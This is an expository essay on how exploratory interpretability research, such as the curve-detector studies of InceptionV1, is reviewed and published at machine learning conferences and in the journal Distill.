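# Publishing and Reviewing Exploratory Interpretability Research

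## What exploratory interpretability work is and what publication is meant to do for it

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its output. Engineers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network is good at a task such as sorting photographs or continuing a sentence. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, and a researcher can read every one of the numbers and still have no idea what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because people built neural networks and can inspect them completely, yet have to study them much as a naturalist studies an animal.

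Much interpretability research is exploratory. The researcher examines a network without a fixed hypothesis or a prediction to test, and reports what they find. Such findings are awkward to publish because they tend to be pictures and descriptions, they seldom show an improvement over another method, and a reviewer who asks which hypothesis the paper tested will not get a satisfying answer.

### What the researchers saw in InceptionV1

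A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each hold one number while the network processes an input. That number is the neuron's activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activations x₁, x₂, … of the previous layer by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds the products to a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

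InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A group at OpenAI reports spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons in such networks. The group's essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published in the online journal Distill, describes a family of neurons in one of the model's early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. The group called them curve detectors. A curve at a particular angle is an example of a feature, the field's term for a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons appears to represent.

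The group adjusted the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got pictures of curves. They collected the ImageNet photographs that activated it most and found curves at the expected angle, while photographs that activated it moderately had flatter or tilted curves. They drew artificial curves and varied the angle, curvature and background. They also rotated pictures and found that as one neuron stopped firing, its neighbour started. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. His labels matched the activations well, though he had seen no curve in a fair number of the images that activated the neuron, and closer analysis found faint curves in many of these.

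Olah and colleagues then examined the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of the simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer to each of the later ones. When two detectors have the same preferred angle, the positive weights in their grid form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. They interpret this to mean that the later neuron fires when the earlier ones detect a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. Across the family, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle. Olah and Adam Jermyn later called patterns too intricate to be noise a "signal of structure." A set of connected features like these curve detectors, together with the weights between them, is a circuit.

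All this work is descriptive. No theory of image classification required curve detectors, and the group's work did not depend on finding them. The tests with artificial curves were experiments, and their results could have shown that the label "curve detector" was wrong. But the group chose the label by looking at the neurons, and the experiments mostly added detail, such as how far a curve can tilt before the neuron stops firing and whether straight lines or sharp corners also activate it. The evidence consists of many views of the same neurons that agree with one another, and no accuracy score or other summary statistic could replace them. Olah and colleagues are fairly careful about the limits of this evidence. They do not rule out a rare second kind of stimulus, they acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many small weights, and they call their evidence that the same features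 form in other networks anecdotal.

### The same neurons, described twice more

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several different features. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five features each stands for 25 connections between features. The suspected cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

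A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. In symbols, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where x is the list of activations at one place in the model, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction (a fixed mixture of neurons), and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any given input. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the same model. Some of the resulting features matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles for which the earlier group had found no neuron. The paper is a clear example of exploratory work. Gorton calls it "a very early report" and says that it presents examples without making a systematic case that they are typical.

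*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) revised the account again, using a tool that lets one feature occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. One such feature stayed active for curves at every angle. On the paper's interpretation, the neurons of 2020 and the autoencoder features of 2024 are both fragments of one continuous structure, and the large number of separate autoencoder features is an artefact of the method. This interpretation also makes sense of the earlier, puzzling finding that some curve neurons respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned through 180 degrees, since a component with 18 percent of the structure's variance repeats every 180 degrees.

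Olah and colleagues were right that the neurons respond to curves in the way they described. The idea that the single neuron, or even the single direction, is the right unit for describing this behavior has held up less well. This matters a great deal for reviewing, because a report can describe its observations correctly and still be wrong about what kind of thing it has found, and it is difficult to see how a referee in 2020 could have caught that mistake.

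### Exploratory and confirmatory research

In confirmatory research, researchers choose the hypothesis and the analysis before they see the data. Psychologists came to insist on this after the replication crisis, when many published findings in their field did not hold up when the studies were repeated. Their main remedy was preregistration, which means filing a study's plan in advance so that nobody can present a pattern they found in the data as the hypothesis they set out to test.

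In that debate, "exploratory" became the word for whatever was left over. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, think this is a poor notion of exploration because it lets researchers excuse dubious statistics by labelling them exploratory, and report striking patterns while leaving out the rest. They remark that nobody would send a team to the Arctic without a plan or supplies. In their view, good exploration systematically maps unknown ground, and the standards for it are if anything more demanding.

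Much of this comes from the philosophy of science. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, gave the name "exploratory experimentation" to the work scientists do when they lack a theory of a subject, or even the concepts to state one. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, summarizes Steinle's account in four characteristics. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for if-then regularities, revises or forms concepts to express them, and tries to find the simplest arrangement that still shows the effect. The curve detector work closely matches this description, with a bare drawn arc as the simplest arrangement.

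Michael Faraday's work of 1831 shows why the concepts matter so much. According to Ribe and Steinle's *Exploratory Experimentation* (2002), Faraday had found that a magnet could induce a current in a wire, but only while one moved relative to the other, and he could not state the rule. He held back from publishing and spent months varying the magnets, the wires, and the speed and direction of the motion. He tried without success to describe the motion by the magnet's poles, the direction of the wire, and the points of the compass. Then he tried the curved lines that iron filings form around a magnet, until then a mere curiosity, and could state the rule that a current arises when the wire cuts the lines. He already had most of the observations but had lacked a way to describe them.

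Ribe and Steinle treat exploring and testing as two ends of a spectrum, and a single paper can move along it. Gorton's exploratory paper, for instance, includes a test of a small hypothesis. Gorton found a leftover feature that responded to curves at two angles and suspected that the autoencoder was responsible. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger pressure towards sparsity, the feature shrank as the single-curve features grew.

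Exploratory work also relies on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight directions, and the result of Fel and colleagues suggests how much can depend on the second assumption. Still, neural networks seem well suited to exploration. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, argued from biology that instruments that measure many things at once lead scientists to explore rather than test single hypotheses, because exploring becomes more efficient. Neural networks must be close to the extreme case, since researchers can record every activation.

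### The four jobs of a venue

Whoever has made such a finding needs somewhere to put it. A venue may be a journal, a conference, a website or a forum, and it is easy to talk as though all of them did one thing called publishing. Al-Ubaydli and Pollock (2010), in *The Dissemination of Scholarly Information*, an economic analysis of journals, pull the functions apart. Their list reduces to four jobs:

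- making work public, so that anyone can find it and read it;
- filtering it, so that readers with little time know what to read;
- improving it, through criticism that sends the authors back to fix things;
- certifying it, so that people who hand out jobs and grants, and outsiders generally, can rely on someone else's judgement of its quality.

Journals came to do all of these together more because of printing than because of scholarship. In Al-Ubaydli and Pollock's model, a journal has a fixed cost H and a cost j for each of its N readers, so each reader's share is H/N + j. The journal is viable as long as this share is no more than the cost of getting the work directly from its author and no more than the work is worth to the reader. When copying and posting were expensive, journals easily cost less than direct access, and because their space was limited, they also selected what to publish.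 The internet has brought the cost of direct access close to zero, so journals have little value as distributors, but they may keep their role in selecting work because authors and readers expect to find each other there.

Priem, an information scientist, blames this bundling for the slow pace of reform, since it is hard to change one function while the others depend on it. Sever, writing in 2023 mainly about biomedicine, wants to separate the functions in time. Authors would first post a preprint, a manuscript that no referee has yet approved, and review and filtering would follow in public.

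In exploratory interpretability, some of the four jobs are harder than others. Anyone with a website can do the first. Improvement can also happen without a venue. Olah and colleagues credit neuroscientists with catching weaknesses in their methods. They single out Brian Wandell, who in 2019, before "Zoom In" came out, pressed them on tuning curves (plots of a neuron's response against a property of the stimulus, such as its angle) and on the importance of studying neurons in families. Filtering is harder, since it takes time to tell whether a pattern is deep or only pretty. Certification is the hardest, because the certifier needs a standard that outsiders will accept, and in 2020 the field did not have one.

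### Three standards, and a promise to test

Olah and colleagues describe interpretability as a science without a paradigm, an idea they borrow from the historian Thomas Kuhn. In such a science, researchers have not agreed on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. They write that "there isn't a shared sense of how to evaluate work in interpretability" and set out three candidate approaches.

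Researchers with a background in deep learning often want a benchmark that scores every interpretability method on a common test. Those from human-computer interaction would rather run user studies to see whether explanations help people. Olah and colleagues prefer a third model, natural science, in which researchers study a network as they would an organism and make falsifiable empirical claims about it.

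The first two standards measure whether a method is useful, and it is unclear how either would apply to the curve detectors, which are not a method. The group did build a prototype that traced curves using these neurons, but expected ordinary algorithms designed for the purpose to do better. A benchmark would therefore have scored the prototype, probably low, without testing whether the neurons detect curves.

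Olah and colleagues admit that the natural science standard has its own difficulty, because it is very hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about a whole network. They therefore focus on circuits of a few neurons, which are simple enough to check. In 2020 they could only hope that, with enough effort, researchers would be able to break claims about the whole network down into claims about circuits.

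"Zoom In" also defends qualitative work, noting that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result and changed the world. That is true, but people remember Robert Hooke's drawings because cells turned out to matter, so the example proves less than it seems to. The essay also contains a counterexample. Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, and nothing about them in 1839 showed which would fail. The first two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

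In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues defend observation, but they also insist that claims about circuits are falsifiable. They argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later made falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that seeks step-by-step causal explanations of a network's behaviour. By that definition, a collection of images that activate a neuron looks more like raw material than a finished explanation.

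The complaint that exploratory papers make no predictions is therefore fair to many individual reports, but not to the research programme behind them. For example, the 2020 essay describes a circuit for dog heads, in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other and then join. It proposes testing this account by editing the weights, but leaves the test to a future article. The work on curve detectors went further. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) read an algorithm off the weights, built curve neurons by setting weights by hand, and compared them with the originals on artificial curves. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and angles, which would have been very unlikely if the group had misread the weights. The match does not show that the original neurons do nothing else, but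 the comparison is a real test of the algorithm. It was published more than ten months after the description of the curve detectors.

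## How machine learning conferences review papers and where exploratory results lose

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Acceptance at one of them matters a lot for a researcher's career. Each conference has to filter, improve and certify thousands of papers in three or four months. To manage this, the organisers give reviewers a standard form, which exploratory papers also have to fit.

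### From submission to decision

Authors send NeurIPS a single PDF with at most nine pages of main text, including figures and tables. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, they can add references and appendices after that, and upload code or data in a separate file. They leave their names off because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. They may post a preprint under their names, but they may not submit the same work to another archival venue (one where acceptance counts as formal publication) while NeurIPS is considering it. If a paper breaks the format rules, the organisers can reject it without review, which is called desk rejection.

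Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to review. The organisers use the bids to match reviewers to papers, and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a co-author from the past three years. Each paper has an area chair, who makes sure the reviews arrive, leads the discussion and recommends a decision. A senior area chair supervises about ten area chairs.

The reviewer's main job is to fill in the review form. ICML asks reviewers to rate a paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). NeurIPS uses the same scale for quality, clarity, significance and originality. "Soundness" and "quality" both mean, roughly, that the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain) and give the paper an overall score from 1 to 6.

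| Overall score | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept: flawless, with exceptional impact | Strong accept: flawless, with groundbreaking impact |
| 5 | Accept: solid, high impact in at least one sub-area or moderate-to-high impact in several | Accept: solid, high potential value in at least one sub-area or moderate-to-high impact in several |
| 4 | Weak accept: solid and likely to be useful to others, but with weaknesses such as limited evaluation | Borderline accept: solid, and the merits outweigh weaknesses such as limited evaluation |
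| 3 | Weak reject: clear merits, but the weaknesses outweigh them | Borderline reject: solid, but weaknesses such as limited evaluation outweigh the merits |
| 2 | Reject: for instance technical flaws, weak evaluation or poor reproducibility | Reject: for instance technical flaws, weak evaluation or poor reproducibility |
| 1 | Strong reject: for instance well-known results | Strong reject: for instance well-known results |

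Authors can reply to the reviews. At ICML they write a rebuttal, the reviewer responds, and the authors write once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters each time. NeurIPS allows 10,000 characters per review. Authors can report new results in their replies, but they cannot revise the paper, upload files or include links, except to code that a reviewer has requested. Before authors reply, the NeurIPS area chair tells them whether the paper is likely to be rejected, needs clarification or is almost certain to be accepted, and which points matter most.

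Finally, the reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper without the authors. The area chair settles on a recommendation with the senior area chair, and the program chairs, who run the conference, review the proposed decisions. NeurIPS tells reviewers that area chairs rarely overrule a unanimous verdict. To do so, an area chair must write a justification as thorough as a full review.

### What the instructions say about originality and the state of the art

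The reviewer instructions are more favorable to exploratory work than one might expect. ICML tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that work which "demonstrates improved understanding" is equally valuable. NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines have almost the same passage, but their example is "improved efficiency, fairness, etc." instead of understanding. Both conferences also list new insights and deeper understanding among the signs of originality.

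Neither conference requires a paper to beat the best reported result on a task. Under significance, ICML asks reviewers whether small or specialised improvements might open up new lines of research or be of practical use, but this still assumes that the paper improves something. NeurIPS asks whether a paper handles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work" and whether it advances understanding "in a demonstrable way".

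NeurIPS goes further for some kinds of paper. It tells reviewers of theory papers that a new algorithm need not outperform the best applied methods and that the paper needs no experiments. In its evaluations and datasets track, it tells reviewers of new benchmarks that "Beating a baseline is not required." It also reminds area chairs that "new approaches can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results" and that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't".

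### An exploratory report meets the form

Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS requires each submission to have one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired (work designed around a real application), Concept & Feasibility (a risky idea with early results) and Negative Results. None of these is for descriptive work, such as the description of curve detector neurons. Concept & Feasibility seems closest, but NeurIPS reserves it for "highly novel ideas" that could change how the field works, which is hard to claim for a description of some neurons in an early layer. The group behind the curve detectors would most likely have to choose General. Reviewers of General papers have to consider the question, "Is this a complete piece of work or work in progress?" That question would probably have counted against Gorton's paper on sparse autoencoders, which presents itself as early work.

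The format is also a problem, because the case for curve detectors rests on many views of the neurons and nine pages have room for only a few. An interactive figure would let readers browse the other neurons and images, but it does not work on a PDF page. The group could put more pictures in an appendix and an interactive version in the supplementary file, but reviewers do not have to open supplementary material, and NeurIPS advises them to be wary of links and to run submitted code only in an isolated environment. Reviewers would therefore mostly see a few images that the authors had picked, and a careful reviewer should be suspicious of that.

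Reviewers then score the paper. Its originality score should be safe, but its soundness score is less so, because ICML tells reviewers to check "whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments", and the group had no hypothesis when they began. The greatest risk is how reviewers interpret "evaluation", which appears in three of the six rows of the table above. The group's tests with artificial curves and rotated images should qualify if the word means any serious check of the claims, but the group has nothing to report if it means a comparison with a baseline (an existing method used as a yardstick) on an agreed metric.

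Some evidence suggests that reviewers lean towards the narrower meaning. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) lists criteria drawn from a set of reviews. One primary reason for rejection on that list is a missing baseline, too few datasets, or no ablation, which is a test that removes part of a system to see what the part contributes. Perceived lack of novelty is another of the most common reasons.

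Novelty can also have a narrow meaning. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) argued that nearly every call for papers asked for "novel" research without defining it, that people usually took this to mean a new algorithm or model, and that this discouraged observational work. The current wording at ICML and NeurIPS addresses this problem, but it is less clear whether reviewers' habits have changed. At ICLR, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a paper's overall rating correlates most strongly with its contribution score, followed by its soundness score. A reviewer who finds a description correct but does not consider it a contribution can therefore easily rate the paper low.

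Reviewers also check claims of novelty for themselves. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined reviews of 182 ICLR papers, chosen because their reviewers had discussed novelty at length. It found that reviewers compared the papers with earlier work instead of accepting the authors' account of that work. This is good practice, but it is probably harder when the closest earlier work is on a website or a forum.

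The rebuttal would not help the group much. If a reviewer suspected that the group had shown only its best images, the natural reply would be to show a hundred random ones, but NeurIPS does not let authors upload them. The group could describe the images in words or report a count. A missing baseline is much easier to address in a rebuttal, because the new result is a number and fits in the text box.

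A sympathetic area chair could still follow the NeurIPS advice about unfashionable subjects, and a small change to the review form might also help. The 2026 review form for AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, has scores for soundness, significance and novelty but also has a separate section for non-conventional contributions.

### The argument against summary statistics

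In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that the demand for numbers can mislead researchers. They criticize summary statistics, which are single numbers, such as an accuracy or an average, that stand in for a large body of data. They begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. The four look nothing alike on a graph, but anyone who saw only the statistics would think they were the same.

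Mature sciences routinely rely on such numbers, and Olah and Jermyn think this works because researchers in those fields know the candidate explanations. A physicist can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a specific rival theory by measuring a quantity for which the two theories predict different values. But if nobody has thought of the true explanation, it may predict nearly the same value as one of the two theories, and the measurement will appear to confirm that theory even though it is false. Even if the value fits neither, a single number gives researchers very little information about what the missing explanation might be. Olah and Jermyn give the example of a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who could not have considered nuclear physics. They believe interpretability is in a similar position, since researchers still disagree about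 whether "feature" is even the right concept.

Olah and Jermyn also complain about papers that define a metric, state that it captures some property of interest, and then carefully measure the metric. The error bars in such a paper show only how precisely the authors measured the metric, so readers can't use them to judge whether it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn include themselves in this criticism, because their own training technique, tanh regularization, looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features it produced.

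They suggest two reasons why researchers keep using these numbers. Line plots and tables work in almost any field, whereas richer data needs a custom display. Familiar formats are also easy to defend, because a researcher who uses them is, at worst, still recognisably doing science. They add that most researchers trained in mature fields and may have brought the wrong instincts with them. This is their impression, offered without data, but it would explain why reviewers might read "evaluation" narrowly even when the instructions allow a broader reading.

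This argument is a convincing warning about premature metrics. It would be a poor excuse for not measuring anything, but Olah and Jermyn do not use it that way. They want quantitative research "when appropriate" and think that qualitative work helps researchers choose the right quantities. Their example also supports measurement, since plotting data like Anscombe's requires measuring something first.

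The argument is also weaker once a researcher has a claim to make. "This neuron detects curves" is a hypothesis, even if it came from looking at pictures, and it has obvious alternatives, such as that the neuron responds to any edge. Cammarata measured how well the label fitted by sorting images by hand, without any benchmark or competing method. He found doubtful cases that he would have missed by looking only at a page of the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

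How much measurement a paper needs depends on what it claims. One striking example can be enough to show that something exists. Olah and Jermyn point out that Robert Hooke's drawing of cells would be just as convincing if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out. But one striking example of a neuron cannot show that such neurons are common, that the neuron's label covers most of what it does, or that the network relies on it, because these are claims about quantities. Rejecting a description because it has no accuracy score is the mistake Olah and Jermyn describe, but reviewers can fairly ask how often the pattern occurs, which the paper should have reported.

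### What studies of reviewing have found

The best evidence on conference review comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 25.9 percent. Each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted.

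They traced much of this to differences of opinion. Their model splits the score yᵢⱼ that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, bⱼ is how generous or harsh the reviewer generally is, and εᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to around 6,000 scores and estimated the variances of the three parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With bⱼ removed, the shared part accounted for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation.

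The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, in a year with 9,122 submissions and more than 8,000 reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed 882 duplicated papers. The committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0 percent. Committees accepting papers at random at the same average rate, p = 0.227, would have disagreed about 2p(1 − p), or 35.1 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent. The committees agreed even less about which papers to select for talks and other special attention. One picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

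Some of this disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted adjacent borderline verdicts as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0 percent. They also asked the chairs of papers with split decisions to look at the other committee's reviews. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48 percent of the responses, stood by their own committee in 45 percent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. Other cases involved a real dispute about the contribution's value, or a serious flaw that one committee had missed.

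Later studies have similar results. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate the noise in reviewing, without duplicating any papers. Its simulated committees disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews from many venues and finds that independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

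These results show that review is noisy for all papers, but not that exploratory papers do worse than others. An experiment with two committees could not detect a prejudice they share, because it would not make them disagree. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers by their number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong. They also see some value in disagreement, since "it could prevent a particular type of paper being consistently discriminated against". If many reviewers undervalue description, noise gives a descriptive paper some chance of being assigned to reviewers who do not.

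This matters more as language models begin to take part in reviewing. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can agree with each other much more than the human committees at NeurIPS did. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook describes a planned experiment in which reviewers could use a model on some of their papers but not on others. Greater consistency would improve reviewing if the models judged well, but if they had learned to expect a baseline in every paper, authors of exploratory work would lose the chance of being assigned reviewers who don't require one.

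Two other studies come closer to showing what reviewers value. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that the authors presented as a merit. Performance appeared as a merit in 96 percent of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85 percent and novelty in 77 percent. Novelty mostly meant a new method or theoretical result. Pairs of researchers agreed on 87 percent of their judgements about sentences, but their agreement about the values in each paper was only moderate by a stricter measure that corrects for chance.

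Birhane and colleagues reason that authors write to win over reviewers, so successful papers show what authors think reviewers want. This is plausible and probably the best evidence that a descriptive paper starts at a disadvantage, but it is indirect. They did not read any reviews, had no rejected papers for comparison, and chose papers by citations, which may favour methods that other people can use. A paper can also mention performance without depending on it.

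*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of how much each paper later changed the direction of research. Papers with high and low scores had nearly identical distributions on this measure. Cortes and Lawrence had earlier found no significant correlation between scores and later citations among 414 accepted papers from 2014, although they did find one among the rejected papers they could trace. Reviewers seem able to recognise weak papers, but they are much worse at recognising which good ones will matter. This is discouraging for exploratory work, whose value often lies in what other people later do with it. Reviewers who cannot predict a paper's influence are not necessarily prejudiced against it. Mistaken rejections can still do harm, because according to *Catalyst Papers*, 71 percent of the papers that ICLR rejects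 disappear from the scholarly record.

### The case for demanding falsifiable claims

There is a good argument that interpretability needs stricter reviewers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and that pictures make this worse. A vivid image can convince people they understand a network even when the image doesn't represent it faithfully. Researchers who judge images by eye can also unintentionally pick the ones that suit them, or see what they hoped to see.

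Their main example is the saliency map, a heat map that is supposed to show which parts of an image led a network to its decision. Saliency maps were popular and looked sensible. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several saliency methods by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as they had with the trained weights, and these often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People had found the maps convincing because edges stand out to humans too.

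Leavitt and Morcos's other example is the study of single neurons, including work by Olah's group. Many researchers had looked for neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, assuming that such neurons were important. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity and found that the networks mostly did not need it, and that some performed better without it.

They illustrate what they want instead with four hypotheses, ordered from weakest to strongest. The first, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), is too vague to be proved wrong. The second predicts that researchers will find feature-selective neurons. This could be false, but confirming it would reveal little about how the network works. The third, which is better, predicts that disabling such neurons will reduce the network's accuracy. The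 strongest predicts that disabling neurons selective for a feature such as curves will reduce accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival possibility, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

By this standard, the discovery of curve detectors is by itself on the second rung, but the later comparison with handmade neurons is much higher. The rival possibility is interesting in hindsight because of what sparse autoencoders and later tools found in the same model. A referee who had read Leavitt and Morcos in 2020 could at least have asked whether the neuron was the right unit.

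The two sides partly agree. Olah and Jermyn also warn about saliency maps, because most of the structure in them may come from the image. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and accept that an interpretability method may simply suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. The two sides still disagree about whether that first step deserves its own paper. Leavitt and Morcos think that showing something exists is usually a weak result, except when there was strong evidence against its existence. That seems a fair test for reviewers. By that test, a paper reporting another neuron with a neat label probably needs an experiment, unless the discovery overturns what people expected.

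Interpretability has since moved towards their position. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal and mechanistic research more often makes claims that an experiment could disprove. But it rates those claims as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that a proper test would need stable units, predictable effects and clear criteria for success, which current methods often lack.

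The review of one well-known paper shows what strict reviewers can contribute. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang et al. (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang et al. traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. They checked whether the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, whether it left anything out and whether it included anything unnecessary.

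They submitted the paper to ICLR, where a critical reviewer noticed that the definition of the task did not match the measurement. The draft described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and what Wang et al. had measured was the difference

logit("Mary") − logit("John")

This is positive whenever the model gives Mary a higher probability than John, even if some third word is more probable than both. The circuit therefore explained only how the model chooses between the two names, not how it completes the sentence.

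The same reviewer questioned the use of an average. Suppose the logit difference on two sentences is 1 and 5 for the full model, but 5 and 1 for the circuit alone. Both average 3, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, although it is off by 4 on each sentence. Olah and Jermyn could have used this as an example of a misleading summary statistic. Wang et al. corrected the definition and toned down several other claims because of the review process. The program chairs also asked for a more critical discussion of the paper's limitations. A researcher who had helped with the rebuttals later wrote that the critical reviews were impressive and that the experience was one reason they thought better of academic peer review.

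Wang et al. made it fairly easy for reviewers to help them by providing a defined task, interventions and numbers. A reviewer could compare the definition with the measurement and find the gap. With only a gallery of images and a label, the same reviewer would have had much less to check. The paper also had faults that no reviewer could have found at the time. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that the paper helped to inspire, later indicated that the circuit was missing important parts.

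## How Distill reviewed and published interpretability research, 2016 to 2021

Distill, the online journal that published "Zoom In" and the work on curve detectors, gave its reviewers a form with no score for novelty and no question about baselines. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google Brain, ran it informally for some months before launching it as a journal in March 2017. Its articles were web pages, many with interactive diagrams. Nielsen (2017) complained in the launch announcement, *Distill*, that most academic journals had ignored the web for almost 30 years. He hoped people would one day do exploratory research inside such articles, by changing a model on the page and seeing what happened.

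### A journal as a source of credit

The founders believed that explanations, interactive articles and visualizations were scarce because institutions did not regard them as real scientific publications. They reasoned that if a journal published such work, the authors would get ordinary academic credit and more people would produce it. The editors' closing statement, Distill (2021), describes the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing.

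Distill needed to look like a journal, so it had peer reviewers, an entry in Google Scholar and a registration with the Library of Congress. Its submission rules excluded anything substantially similar to an article published elsewhere. The editors were cautious even about work that authors had released informally, because they did not want people to see Distill articles as blog posts accompanying papers. The disadvantage for authors was that they could not also send the same work to a conference.

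In other respects the journal was much more flexible than a conference. It set no limit on length and accepted new research, explanations of existing research, essays, and artifacts such as datasets and tools. The editors warned authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, an account of publishing in Distill, Greydanus (2020) describes the journal as a home for qualitative results at a time when a deep learning paper seemed to need a table showing state-of-the-art performance. Conference papers often find a shortcoming in earlier work and propose a fix. According to Greydanus, Distill articles read more like natural science, in which the author collects data, analyses it and reports the findings. Olah had told Greydanus that "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss", which is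 the network's error on data held back from training.

Greydanus's example is *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). Carter, Armstrong and colleagues collected about a million activations from InceptionV1, laid them out on a map with similar ones close together, and generated a picture for each square of the map to show what the network was responding to. When they compared the classes "snorkel" and "scuba diver", they noticed something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side that also counted as evidence for "steam locomotive". They suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Another detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

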